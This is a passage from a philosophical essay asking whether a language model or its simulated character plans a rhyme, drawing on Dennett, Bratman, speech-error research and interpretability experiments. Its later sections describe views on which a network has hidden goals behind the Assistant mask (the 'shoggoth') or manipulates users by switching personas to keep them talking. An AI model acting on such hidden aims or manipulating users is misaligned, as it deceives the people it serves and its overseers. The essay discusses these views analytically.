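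The definition is useful because it is "thin", Dänzer's term for a version of the distinction that assumes no disputed theory. Hornsby's version is "thick" because it includes the claim that explanations by reasons cannot be reduced to explanations by parts. A philosopher who accepts the thin version can still argue for or against that claim. The thin version is also better for asking whose plan "rabbit" was, because a thick version would settle part of the answer by definition.

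### Neighbouring distinctions

An explanation can cite something unconscious and still be personal, so "subpersonal" and "unconscious" differ in meaning. Fromkin (1971), in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, records a speaker who meant to say "stress and pitch" and said "piss and stretch". A follower of Freud might put this down to a wish that the speaker was unaware of. That explanation would be personal because it cites what a person wants, as Drayson points out about Freudian explanations in general. Fromkin gives a subpersonal explanation, suggesting that sounds from the two words changed places while the speaker's brain was assembling the phrase.

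In 1978, Stephen Stich drew a different distinction, between beliefs and what he called subdoxastic states ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). When you see a cup on a table, your visual system locates its edges from differences in the intensity of light. You can't report the values it uses or draw conclusions from them, so the states that carry them are subdoxastic. You can report your belief that there is a cup on the table and draw conclusions from it. But on a theory like Fodor's, that belief is also a computational state, and a subpersonal theory may describe it too. Stich's distinction then separates the states in subpersonal theories that match something we would ordinarily call a belief from those that don't.

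Many philosophers now write "subpersonal state" when they mean "subdoxastic state", and Drayson's survey gives an example of the trouble this causes. José Bermúdez argued that Fodor's theory can't explain how people evaluate their own thoughts, because it concerns subpersonal states and these are cut off from conscious reasoning. But the states in Fodor's theory are subpersonal only in the sense that a theory of a person's parts describes them. Some of them are beliefs, and only subdoxastic states are cut off from conscious reasoning.

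The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for analysing any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns how the system physically carries them out.

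One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, which is why the total doesn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. The algorithmic level covers how it carries digits from one column to the next, and the implementation level covers its gears or circuits. None of these accounts is personal, because a cash register has no reasons for what it does. The personal level is therefore different from Marr's computational level, the highest of his three.

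Ku and colleagues use a language model's training to identify the problem it solves at the computational level. Training rewards the network for predicting the next token, which can explain some behaviour that otherwise seems strange. They report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, correctly counted the letters in a list 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29. The likely reason is that "30" is more common in text, and a network trained on prediction tends to favour common text even when frequency is irrelevant to the task.

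The word "predictor" describes a network at the subpersonal level. It doesn't imply that the network wants to predict, just as "adding machine" doesn't imply that a cash register wants to add.

Dennett's later work contains another set of three, the physical, design and intentional stances, which are strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone playing chess against a computer could use any of them to predict its next move. From the physical stance, they would work from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they would assume that it works as its makers intended and consult the program. From the intentional stance, they would treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do if it wanted to win and knew the rules. Most opponents take the intentional stance because it is the only one quick enough to be useful.

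Dennett allows us to take the intentional stance towards people, chess computers, thermostats and the subsystems of a person's brain. An explanation is therefore not personal just because it uses words like "want" and "know". A linguist might say that a speaker's language system "waits to find out" which noun is coming before choosing an article. The linguist is taking the intentional stance towards a part of the speaker, so the explanation is subpersonal.

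Hornsby thinks that taking the same stance towards a person as towards a thermostat undermines the original distinction, because it leaves nothing that belongs especially to persons. She would separate real attributions of belief from "as if" ones. A word processor may behave as if it believed that its user wants a capital letter after every full stop, but it doesn't believe anything. Dennett regarded the difference between people and simpler systems as one of degree, though he moved towards a more realist view of beliefs in "Real Patterns" (1991). On either view, finding it convenient to describe a network as wanting a rhyme does not show that its behaviour has a personal explanation.

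### A speaker says "an accountant"

Suppose a friend asks Maya what her brother does for a living, and she says, "He's an accountant." She has to say "an" before "accountant", as the Qwen-3 models did when Hanna and Ameisen gave them the same task. English speakers use "an" before a vowel sound, so when Maya says "an", her brain must already have some information about how the next word begins.

That alone doesn't show that she had retrieved "accountant" as a separate word. She might have stored "an accountant" as a ready-made phrase, or said "an" first and then found a noun to fit it. Speech errors are useful here because they separate things that normally occur together.

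Garrett (1975), in *The Analysis of Sentence Production*, analysed about 3,400 speech errors that he and S. R. Shattuck had collected, mainly by writing down what they heard people say. One speaker who meant to say "an aunt's money" said "a money's aunt". The two nouns changed places, and the article fitted the noun that now followed it. If the speaker had stored "an" and "aunt" as a unit, or had settled on "an" first, the result would have been "an money's aunt". So "money", which belonged two words after the article, was available before the article's form was fixed.

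The same thing happens when single sounds move. Fromkin, who collected more than 600 errors, reports "a meeting arathon" for "an eating marathon". The "m" of "marathon" moved to the front of "eating", and "an" became "a". In another case, "a current argument" came out as "an arrent curgument", and "a" became "an".

Fromkin used these errors to work out the order of events. The sounds must change places first, since the article fits the result. The article must then take its form before the brain sends commands to the muscles of the mouth, because the speaker pronounces the adjusted form. The brain seems to apply a rule that is specific to the article, and to apply it late. A general rule against two vowels in a row would not explain the change, since English speakers have no trouble with "America is", where one vowel also follows another.

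Garrett found about 20 errors that called for this sort of adjustment to an article, an ending or a vowel, and the adjustment occurred in every one. The sample is small, and Garrett warns that errors collected by ear are not a random sample, since people notice some kinds more than others. But an exception like "an money's aunt" would be hard to miss, so probably few went unrecorded.

Some speech errors show how early the brain can retrieve a word. Garrett's collection has 97 errors in which two whole words that weren't next to each other changed places. In 48 of these errors, at least two other words came between the two, as in "Although murder is a form of suicide", from a speaker who meant that suicide is a form of murder. But such errors don't show how early the brain usually retrieves a word, and Maya's brain may have retrieved "accountant" only just in time.

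### Who chose "an"?

At the personal level, Maya answered her friend's question. She wanted to tell her friend what her brother does, and she believed he is an accountant. If she had believed he was a plumber, she would have said "a plumber". If asked why she said "an", she might reply that "an" comes before a vowel, though she probably didn't think about it when she spoke.

Her speech system, meanwhile, retrieved the word "accountant" and its sounds, placed it after an article, gave the article the form used before a vowel, and sent the resulting instructions to her lips, tongue and larynx. This explains how she said "an" at the right moment without thinking about it. It also explains the errors, which a speaker's reasons cannot, since the speaker who said "a money's aunt" had no reason to say it.

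Nobody who knew all this would ask whether Maya or her speech system really chose "an". Her speech system is the part of her that enables her to talk. When it retrieves a word, that is a step in her saying something, just as a muscle's contraction is a step in her raising her hand. The question would make sense if she had been reading out a statement drafted by a lawyer, because she and the lawyer could each have had reasons for choosing the word, whereas her speech system has no reasons of its own.

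"Choose" is also a strong word for Maya's use of "an". She chose to answer, and she may have chosen "accountant" over "he works in finance". After that, she had no decision left to make about the article. Saying that she used "an" correctly and that her speech system selected "an" over "a" does not describe two choices that might have conflicted.

When someone says "a money's aunt" by mistake, we explain the slip by how her speech system works, but we still say that she misspoke. We don't treat her speech system as a second agent that wanted to talk about somebody's aunt.

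## What planning requires, and whether a mechanism can do it

When Maya said "an accountant", her speech system retrieved the noun early, and this led to the noun and also determined the article before it. Hanna and Ameisen would count the same process in a language model as planning, since it meets both of their conditions. Yet it would be strange to say that Maya planned to say "an". What they define as planning happens constantly in ordinary speech, often when nobody is planning anything in the usual sense. Philosophers of action have tried to spell out what else planning in the usual sense requires.

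### What an intention does

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) developed an influential account of planning in people, which he illustrates with a trip home in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). Bratman thinks that intentions about the future have a distinct role, which people neglect when they treat an intention as a belief and a desire working together. On that view, someone who raises an arm to hail a cab simply wants a cab and believes that a raised arm will bring one.

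Suppose Bratman intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial, because it leaves open how to get to the airport. Bratman now has to decide that, and Bratman's other plans limit the options. The afternoon limousine won't do, because Bratman has arranged to see an old friend then. A cab or a bus after the meeting would work, so only those two are worth comparing for speed and cost.

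Bratman argues that people plan like this because they may not have time to deliberate when they have to act, and because they need to coordinate what they do now with what they and other people will do later. An intention can serve these purposes only if it works in certain ways.

| Condition | In Bratman's trip | What would match it in the couplet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of conduct | When it is time for the cab, Bratman takes it. | The early "rabbit" causes the line to end on "rabbit". |
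| Means-end coherence | The plan to fly leads to a plan for reaching the airport. | The early "rabbit" leads to wording that "rabbit" can complete. |
| Ruling out incompatible options | The afternoon limousine is not a candidate. | Endings and wordings that conflict with "rabbit" drop out. |
| Stability | Bratman doesn't reopen the question of Sunday's flight without a good reason. | "Rabbit" survives small changes to the text and gives way to large ones. |

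For Bratman, being committed to Sunday's flight means having a state that plays these roles and is subject to the norms that go with them, so commitment is not a fifth item on this list. The norms matter because someone who plans to fly but never works out how to reach the airport is being irrational.

These requirements do not exclude machines. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the account into a design for an artificial agent. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, and an override makes the agent reconsider a plan when a conflicting option signals an important enough problem or opportunity. They also distinguish the plans an agent has adopted from the recipes it only knows. A network that has learned how couplets usually go has something like a recipe. The early "rabbit" is more specific, since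 it concerns the ending of one particular line, but it could still fall short of an adopted plan.

### The couplet, condition by condition

The evidence is best for control of conduct. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line ended differently, and when they injected another word, the line usually ended with that word.

Language models show only partial means-end coherence. In Claude, the "rabbit" features promoted a comparison that allowed the line to reach its ending. Smaller models seem to do this over shorter stretches. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features in the Qwen-3 models that push towards a particular word, such as "night", slightly before it appears. They boosted these features while the models continued 100 simple children's stories. The larger models sometimes produced a whole phrase that made room for the word, such as "in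 the night" or "had a recurring dream". Few continuations did all three of containing the word, preparing for it and making sense, and the result depended heavily on how strongly the researchers boosted the feature.

Bratman's demand for coherence also applies to everything an agent plans, but Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models they studied have no general planning mechanism. A model may learn to prepare for "accountant" but not for a rhyme, simply because choosing the right article ("a" or "an") reduces its training loss more.

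An intention rules out incompatible options, but the model doesn't seem to have done this in the couplet, at least at the newline. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active there, and a line can't end on both. Bratman requires a person's plans to be consistent with one another, so the two words look more like options still under consideration than like a plan and its rejected rival. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended on "habit", so that option was still available. The network may have settled on one word later in the line, but nobody has shown where.

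Bratman's filter removes an option because it conflicts with a plan. When the network raises the probability of "like", the probability of every other word falls, but this isn't evidence of such a filter. Probabilities add up to one, so the others would fall whatever the reason for favouring "like". To look for a filter, researchers could boost a wording that suits "habit" and not "rabbit", then check whether the "rabbit" features counteract it.

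None of the couplet experiments tested stability, which Bratman regards as a defining feature of intention. Bratman imagines someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. They might prefer the concert if they thought it through again, but that would take time and could upset other arrangements, so it is often reasonable just to go in. If they learn that they can't get in at all, they have to reconsider.

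In an equivalent experiment, researchers would let Claude write half of the second line, then change a word. One change would make "habit" a slightly better ending than "rabbit", and another would make "rabbit" impossible. If Claude still ended the line with "rabbit" after the first change but not after the second, that would look like a stable plan.

The existing results can't replace this experiment. The network computes its activations at the newline once, and later passes can read them but can't alter them. The record of "rabbit" therefore lasts whatever happens next, but a lasting record doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. Lindsey and colleagues found that swapping in "green" after the newline had no effect on the ending. A simpler explanation than resistance to a change of plan is that later computation gets the target from the newline, so a change made elsewhere doesn't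 reach it.

### Two fallacies

Some philosophers would deny that a network had planned anything, even if it met all of Bratman's conditions. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that only a human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be conscious. In 1971 Anthony Kenny used this remark against scientists who apply such words to brains and electrical systems. Kenny called this mistake the homunculus fallacy, because its crudest version explains what a person does by imagining a little person inside.

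The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made a narrower charge in a 2003 book on neuroscience, and defended it against two critics in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (Bennett and Hacker, 2006). The mistake, which they call the mereological fallacy after mereology, the study of parts and wholes, is to credit a part with something that only the whole can intelligibly do. People decide things, but Bennett and Hacker think "the brain decides" is senseless rather than false, because nothing a brain does could count as deciding. A small child who sees the cat run under the sofa can show that she thinks it is there by going to look for it, or by seeming puzzled if she finds no cat, but part of a brain can't do these things.

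They insist that this is not Dennett's distinction between persons and mechanisms, because it also applies within mechanisms. Only the whole aeroplane flies, not its engines, even though flying is an entirely mechanical process.

"The model plans its rhymes" doesn't commit the mereological fallacy, because its subject is the whole network, but "The 'rabbit' feature plans the line" would. Bennett and Hacker say that applying mental words to a computer is a different kind of mistake. In their view, calculating requires a grasp of concepts and an understanding of rules, which computers lack. They think a computer, like a slide rule, gives the right answer without anything having calculated it.

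That comparison is weak for a system that can discuss what it has written. Bennett and Hacker allow that a little girl believes, in a reduced sense, that her father is a doctor, because she says so and can point to his office when asked where the doctor is. A chatbot also passes some of the verbal tests for belief. But if anything here behaves like a human being, it is the character whose words appear on the screen. The network itself outputs a list of probabilities, so a test based on human-like behaviour favours the character over the network.

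### Sort-of planning and literal planning

Dennett answered the homunculus fallacy by dividing an intelligent task among simpler and simpler parts until the last ones need no intelligence. Against Bennett and Hacker, he added that parts of the brain can "sort of" believe things without having full beliefs, much as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker reply that this is like calling a brain sort of an ocean because it has waves. They argue that the child meets some of the ordinary tests for belief, while a piece of brain meets none.

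The couplet suits Dennett's approach. No single step from the sound of "grab it" to the word "like" takes any intelligence, but together the steps do something a planner does. This likeness to a planner is useful because it leads to a prediction, unlike the likeness between brains and oceans in the ocean joke. If the network is preparing for an ending, then changing the ending should change the preparation, and in Claude it did.

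Bennett and Hacker could answer that the prediction comes from the causal account of the features, and that "plans" adds nothing to it. They would be right about the couplet, which is a good reason to give the causal account along with the verb, but that doesn't make the verb meaningless.

Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, makes the bolder argument that when biologists report that neurons prefer certain inputs or that fruit flies decide, readers should take them literally unless there is good reason not to. Biologists have written this way in reviewed papers for decades. "The earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor because pirouetting is something dancers do, but planets and dancers both rotate in the same sense of the word, however little else they share. Figdor thinks most common verbs, including psychological ones, are like "rotate".

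Figdor supports this with evidence from linguistics. Linguists arrange verbs from general to specific, placing "pirouette" below "rotate" because pirouetting is a way of rotating. If "prefer" and "decide" applied only to humans, they should mostly be among the more specific verbs, occur infrequently and sound figurative when applied to anything else. Figdor argues that they don't fit this pattern.

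In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a blog post about the 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor accepts that a literal claim can be false, and that neurons might turn out not to prefer anything. Figdor limits literalism to living things for now, but adds that advances in artificial intelligence may remove the limit. In a reply to a reader, Figdor also rejects Dennett's series of ever more stupid parts, because Figdor sees no general rule that a part must do something simpler than the whole does, and gives rotation as a counterexample.

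If "plan" is like "rotate", then "the model plans its rhymes" is literally true of Claude 3.5 Haiku in at least some poems, though the evidence doesn't cover all of them.

Figdor's argument is difficult to extend to this case, however, because the biologists' verbs were already in long use, whereas Hanna and Ameisen had to stipulate a technical meaning for "latent planning" before they could test for it. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor treats the technical reading as the strongest rival to literalism, but objects that it makes the non-human ability a weaker version of the human one without any independent reason for taking humans as the standard. This is a fair objection to ranking the two abilities, but one can distinguish them without ranking them.

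*What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) offers a less dramatic explanation, in which most of these uses extend senses the words already had, possibly senses that concern only behaviour. This seems the most plausible account of "the model plans its rhymes". People said that chess programs were planning an attack long before anyone studied how language models write couplets, and listeners didn't conclude that the program had decided anything in the way a person does.

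### Plans of action

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether explaining how language models act requires beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that models represent the world, but that this isn't enough. According to interpretationism, a view they associate with Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has desires if its behaviour is complex enough for goals to explain it best. Its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for that behaviour to achieve those goals. An early representation of "rabbit" is far too little to meet this standard.

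Some of their evidence comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues (2024) that tested two ChatGPT models. The older model tended to make more generous offers if it had already played the responder. The newer model's offers stayed the same, but it asked for less as responder if it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests an ability to reason about other players. The results are weak evidence of a plan, because the record of the earlier round could influence a later answer without the model having worked out a strategy.

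Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and programming tools, provide better evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write the code, run tests and try something else when a test fails. They often write out a list of steps and then follow it. This is much closer to Bratman's account than the couplet is. The list is a partial plan, the agent has to work out how to carry out each step, and a failed test is a reason to reconsider.

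Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. The user sets the agent's goal, and an agent without lasting memory starts each session afresh. These points don't seem very damaging, since a client sets a builder's goal too, and a plan needs to last only as long as the job. Their other worries are more serious. They cite an argument by the philosopher Raphaël Millière that training a model to be helpful and harmless gives it shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. More generally, a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to find one goal behind that behaviour. This instability differs from the kind that concerns Bratman, who asks whether one agent sticks to a plan over time.

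Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour. The replies imply different planners, because an agent that exists for one conversation resembles a character, whereas a goal present in every conversation would more naturally belong to the network. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open and call the evidence suggestive but not decisive.

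A deflationist, who thinks all such talk of minds is misplaced, could explain the couplet by its origins, arguing that training on verse rewarded whatever helped to predict rhymes, so we needn't suppose that the network plans. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the etiological strategy. It is weak here, because the mechanism still exists and affects the line, however training produced it.

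The argument they call the robustness strategy is harder to answer. They give the example of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should start to doubt that the student understands arithmetic. Similarly, something that can plan should be able to plan across many tasks, but the largest Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen closely examined prepares for the word "accountant" and hardly at all for a rhyme. On this view, the experiments have found a set of separate tricks.

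Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. But that kind of explanation doesn't cover the small models that wrote "there are 1 dog", because planning would have required letting the coming number determine the verb. So the deflationist has a good case against a general capacity for planning in small models, but a much weaker one against saying that Claude planned a particular line, if "planned" means only that a representation of the ending shaped the words before it.

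### Two questions in "who planned?"

The word "plan" therefore has a thin sense and a thick one. In the thin sense, a system plans if it represents a later outcome, and that representation helps produce the outcome and shapes the steps toward it. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned some of its rhymes in this sense. In the thick sense, a planner is committed to an end in the way Bratman describes, and so works out the means, sets aside options that conflict with the end and doesn't readily reconsider it. Nobody has shown that a network does all of this when it writes a couplet.

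Someone who asks who planned "rabbit" may want to know what represented the word early and used it to shape the line. That was the host network, and it would be the same if the couplet had no speaker. But they may instead want to know who decided to end on "rabbit". Suppose the story went on to describe the poet trying "habit", crossing it out and insisting on "rabbit" even though a friend preferred "habit". The story would then give readers good grounds for calling the poet committed to "rabbit", even if they knew nothing about the activations at the newline.

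## What stands in the place of the person when a network simulates a character

Dennett's distinction fits Maya easily because her speech system is part of her. In the story about the carrot couplet, the network isn't part of the poet, even though the poet seems to take Maya's place and the network that of her speech system. The network also writes the friend who prefers "habit" and the narrator who describes them both, and it may later write a recipe for soup. Its relation to the poet could be like a brain's relation to a person, or like a playwright's to a character.

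### Romeo, Shakespeare and Shakespeare's brain

The first fourteen lines that Romeo and Juliet speak to each other, in Act 1 of Shakespeare's play, form a sonnet. Romeo calls Juliet's hand a shrine and his lips two pilgrims, ready to make up for his rough touch "with a tender kiss". "Kiss" rhymes with "this", two lines earlier.

There are three ways to explain why the word "kiss" appears in Romeo's speech to Juliet. Romeo wants to kiss her and is trying to talk her into it. Shakespeare presumably wanted a word that would rhyme with "this" and bring the speech to its point. And Shakespeare's brain retrieved the word and its sounds in time for him to write it.

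Shakespeare and Shakespeare's brain are one agent described at two levels, like Maya and her speech system. Romeo and Shakespeare are different agents, if we can speak of Romeo as an agent at all. They have different reasons, and their aims can conflict, since Romeo wants a life with Juliet and Shakespeare wants both characters to die by the end of Act 5. So it makes sense to ask whether Romeo or Shakespeare wanted the rhyme, and the natural answer is Shakespeare.

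The end of the sonnet supports that answer. Juliet says that saints do not move, though they grant requests "for prayers' sake". Romeo replies, "Then move not, while my prayer's effect I take", and kisses her. Juliet speaks the first half of the rhyme and Romeo the second. If Shakespeare chose "sake" to prepare for "take", his plan included both characters' lines. Juliet could hardly have made that plan, because she doesn't know what Romeo is about to say.

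But a playwright can also make the verse part of the story. In *As You Like It*, Orlando greets Rosalind with a line of blank verse, and Jaques complains about it and leaves. A director could likewise have Romeo make up the poem on the spot and enjoy his own rhymes. Romeo and Shakespeare would then both want "kiss" to rhyme. The poet with the carrot couplet needs no such staging, because the poet is already trying to rhyme.

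### Two readings of "predictor"

"Was it the poet's plan or the predictor's?" is ambiguous, because "predictor" may refer to something like Shakespeare's brain or to something like Shakespeare.

On the first reading, the predictor is a mechanism with no aims of its own. The question is then like asking whether Maya or her speech system chose "an".

On the second reading, the predictor is an agent that writes the poet's lines to achieve an aim of its own. Asking whether the poet or the predictor wanted the rhyme is then like asking whether Romeo or Shakespeare did. The fact that developers trained the network to predict is not enough evidence for this view. Training explains why the network has its parameters, but it doesn't follow that the network is trying to predict. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people rarely eat in order to have descendants.

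It also matters whether the network's supposed aim is to predict text or to portray a character. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, a network in a conversation writes most of the text it predicts. An agent that wanted only to predict the next token correctly could therefore make the text predictable by repeating one word, while one that wanted to portray a poet convincingly would look for a good rhyme. Claude's couplet fits the aim of portraying better than the aim of predicting, but it fits a mechanism with no aim just as well.

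### Four models of the relation

People who write about chatbots compare the network and the character to several more familiar pairs, each of which suggests one of the two readings.

| Model | The network is like | The character is like | "Predictor" means | Who could have planned "rabbit" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain and person | a brain | the person whose brain it is | a mechanism | the character |
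| Performer and role | an actor or author | a role | an agent | the performer, and perhaps the character too |
| Engine and inhabitant | the physics of a simulated world | someone who lives there | a mechanism | the character |
| Text and fictional character | a device that produces a text | a figure in the story | a mechanism | nobody, except in the story |

Dennett's distinction applies without adjustment only to the brain and the person. Dänzer defines a subpersonal statement as one about a person's parts or internal organisation. A simulation engine is also a mechanism, but it isn't part of anyone who lives in the simulation, just as gravity isn't part of a person. If an inhabitant has anything like a brain, it must be only part of what the engine computes.

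The performer model, like Shakespeare's case, involves three things: an actor, the actor's brain and a role. If a network were an agent, it would still have a mechanism, and one could explain its aims at the personal level and its features at the subpersonal level. The role would be distinct from both the agent and the mechanism.

If the character is only a figure in a text, there is no person for a subpersonal explanation to be about. We can explain how the network produced the poet's words, but this doesn't explain how the poet's mind works, any more than describing a printing press explains Hamlet's indecision.

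### From the shoggoth to the operating system

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about how much agency the network has apart from the characters it simulates. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about preferred outcomes.

AI researchers illustrate the most extreme version of the performer model with the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The monster stands for the network, which wears the Assistant as a mask. "Predictor" here means an agent, because on this view the network has its own goals, plays the Assistant for reasons people may be unable to understand, and could stop playing it. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an actor who could make Hamlet call for higher pay for actors, but an actor is human, and a shoggoth's psychology might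 be nothing like ours.

At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. The Assistant has goals, but the engine doesn't. In the strict version of this view, the network is still purely a predictor after post-training. A looser version allows small additions, such as a filter that keeps sexual content out of everything the simulation produces, but doesn't count the filter as a new agent.

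The router view falls between these extremes. Suppose developers train a model to keep users talking. The network might develop a mechanism that tries one persona after another until one holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue the goal of keeping users talking, even if no single persona had that goal. Marks and colleagues stress how limited such a router would be. It might work by simple pattern-matching, and its output would always come through some persona. The router could select a poet persona, but the choice of "rabbit" over "habit" would presumably depend on the poet.

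Other views add a further character. Marks and colleagues use "actor" to mean a human-like persona that the network simulates and that in turn plays the Assistant. A faithful actor sets personal goals aside while in character, and an unfaithful one lets them distort the performance. There might also be an implied author telling a story in which the Assistant appears. The story might start with a helpful Assistant and lead to its corruption, as *Breaking Bad* does with its hero, without the Assistant intending this. Marks and colleagues add that a story could head in some direction even without an author whose psychology one could study.

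An implied author could plan a rhyme that runs across two speakers, as Shakespeare could. But the network would be simulating that author too, so the author would be one more character and the network would again be in the position of Shakespeare's brain. So if an implied author planned "rabbit", the plan belonged to neither the poet alone nor the predictor.

When a user asks Claude for a story about a poet, the Assistant is the author, the poet is the Assistant's character, and the network computes the words of both. When a base model continues the same story, there is no Assistant, and the only author is the one the text implies.

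The comparison with authors also helps interpret mistakes. Marks and colleagues imagine a character who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake. Similarly, when a couplet fails to rhyme, the network may be accurately portraying a bad poet or failing to portray a good one.

Marks and colleagues don't choose between these views, but they give two reasons why most of a chatbot's agency might come from its personas. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities that the base model already has. And a network that can already simulate helpful people has little need to develop a new kind of agent to behave like one. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals instead of starting over.

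Networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games to imitate, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from a persona. There is more opportunity for this to happen in language models as developers do more post-training. The obvious place to look for it is in cases where a character's aims and the network's aims would lead to different text.

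### Playing a character and being one

An actor playing Hamlet doesn't want revenge on Claudius, but someone with all of Hamlet's beliefs and desires would. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the systems we talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. According to the definition quoted in Congdon (2025), *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it also has real beliefs. Chalmers admits that this standard is easy to meet, and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs too.

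A quasi-intention to end on "rabbit" would also be easy to have, because it depends only on behaviour. A system could have one without representing "rabbit" early, provided that its lines kept leading up to their rhymes. Interpretability experiments would show how the system produces this behaviour, but they wouldn't be needed to show that it has the quasi-intention.

Chalmers also distinguishes role-playing a character from realising it. To realise a character is to have its mental states, or at least its quasi-mental ones, instead of acting them out. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes his remark from a Twitter debate: "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." On this view, the network relates to the Assistant as a brain relates to a person.

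Chalmers proposes testing how "sticky" the character is, as Berger and Dung explain in *Mask or Mind?*. An actor stops being Hamlet when the play is over. If a system never stopped playing Hamlet, and always did what Hamlet would do, adding that it was only pretending would not help predict or explain its behaviour. Berger and Dung point out that nobody has settled how sticky a character must be. They also note that people who care about mechanisms as well as behaviour could still find a difference inside the system.

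Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind the carrot experiments, objected to Chalmers with the example of John F. Kennedy. A network can write Kennedy's side of a conversation and have him give 1917 as his birth year, but it would be odd to claim that the network realises Kennedy. Lindsey replied that realising the network's own conception of Kennedy sounds a lot like role-playing him. If the Assistant is different, something must make it so, and Lindsey thinks that only experiments can show whether post-training does.

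*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* argues that the Assistant fits the network's circumstances much better than Kennedy does. If a simulated Kennedy tried to telephone Jacqueline or sign a cheque, he would find that nothing happened. He might also notice that he knew far more programming languages than any president of the 1960s. The Assistant expects users, files and a Python interpreter, and usually has them. It would therefore be hard to train a model extensively on real coding tasks and have it continue to model itself as Kennedy.

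This is a good reason to expect the Assistant to be stickier than Kennedy. It is a weaker reason to think that the Assistant's beliefs and desires are the network's own, because even an accurate portrayal is still a portrayal. But stickiness is what matters on Chalmers's test, and the poet in a short story is much more like Kennedy than like the Assistant. If Claude wrote the carrot couplet to answer a user's request, the system might really have, or quasi-have, the intention to rhyme, whereas if Claude wrote it as a line for the poet, the system would only be portraying the poet's intention. Yet the "rabbit" features could function the same way in both cases.

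### Role play without a player

Berger and Dung define role play, as a first approximation, as behaving to some degree like an agent with mental states without having those states. In one of their examples, a researcher asked a GPT model what made it anxious, and it described its racing heart and sweaty palms at the thought of public speaking. The model has no heart or palms, so it was clearly not reporting its own experience.

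Berger and Dung show that people who talk about role play disagree about whether there is an actor behind the role, though such examples suggest one. On their reading of Shanahan and colleagues, the network is only predicting tokens, and it is "role play all the way down". The persona selection model adds that the network has internal representations of what a character believes and wants, and that these drive the text. Some research on deception, according to Berger and Dung, implicitly assumes that models role-play only in some situations and act on their own beliefs and desires in others. Only this last view clearly requires an agent behind the role.

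Berger and Dung also identify a problem for any attempt to say whose the "rabbit" feature is. If researchers find a representation of a belief inside a network, it might be the network's own belief, or the network might be representing what a character believes. Good role play would involve much the same internal states as actually holding the belief. Berger and Dung suggest checking whether a state's content changes when the character changes. Such a change would be evidence that the state belongs to the character.

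Congdon thinks that switching characters is also a serious difficulty for Chalmers. If a chatbot is told to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once. If it is told to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, the conversation continues, but the conversation partner seems to be gone. Congdon concludes that a state so easily reversed is more like a prediction about the context than a belief. This seems right for a villain who lasts two replies, but less so for traits that persist across many contexts. Congdon accepts that Claude models have a few such traits, such as their concern for animal welfare.

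The difference between acting and believing may also depend on how developers build the system. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) argues for caution in attributing beliefs to a simple chatbot, which cannot check what it writes against the world. If a system can consult the outside world, talk of its beliefs becomes more literal. A longer life and a lasting memory could narrow the gap between role play and authenticity for desires and selfhood too.

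### Three layers

Congdon's broader complaint is that much of Chalmers's argument would work just as well for ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, because it concerns what makes a conversational partner persist and has little to do with what modern ones are like. As a more substantive account, Congdon recommends a three-layer model of chatbots' psychology. The layers are rough psychological categories drawn from long experience of talking to chatbots, mainly Claude, and have nothing to do with the layers of a transformer:

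- The surface layer produces stock responses, such as standard refusals and "That's an interesting point". People do something similar when they answer "enjoy your meal" with "you too", even though one of them is only serving the food.
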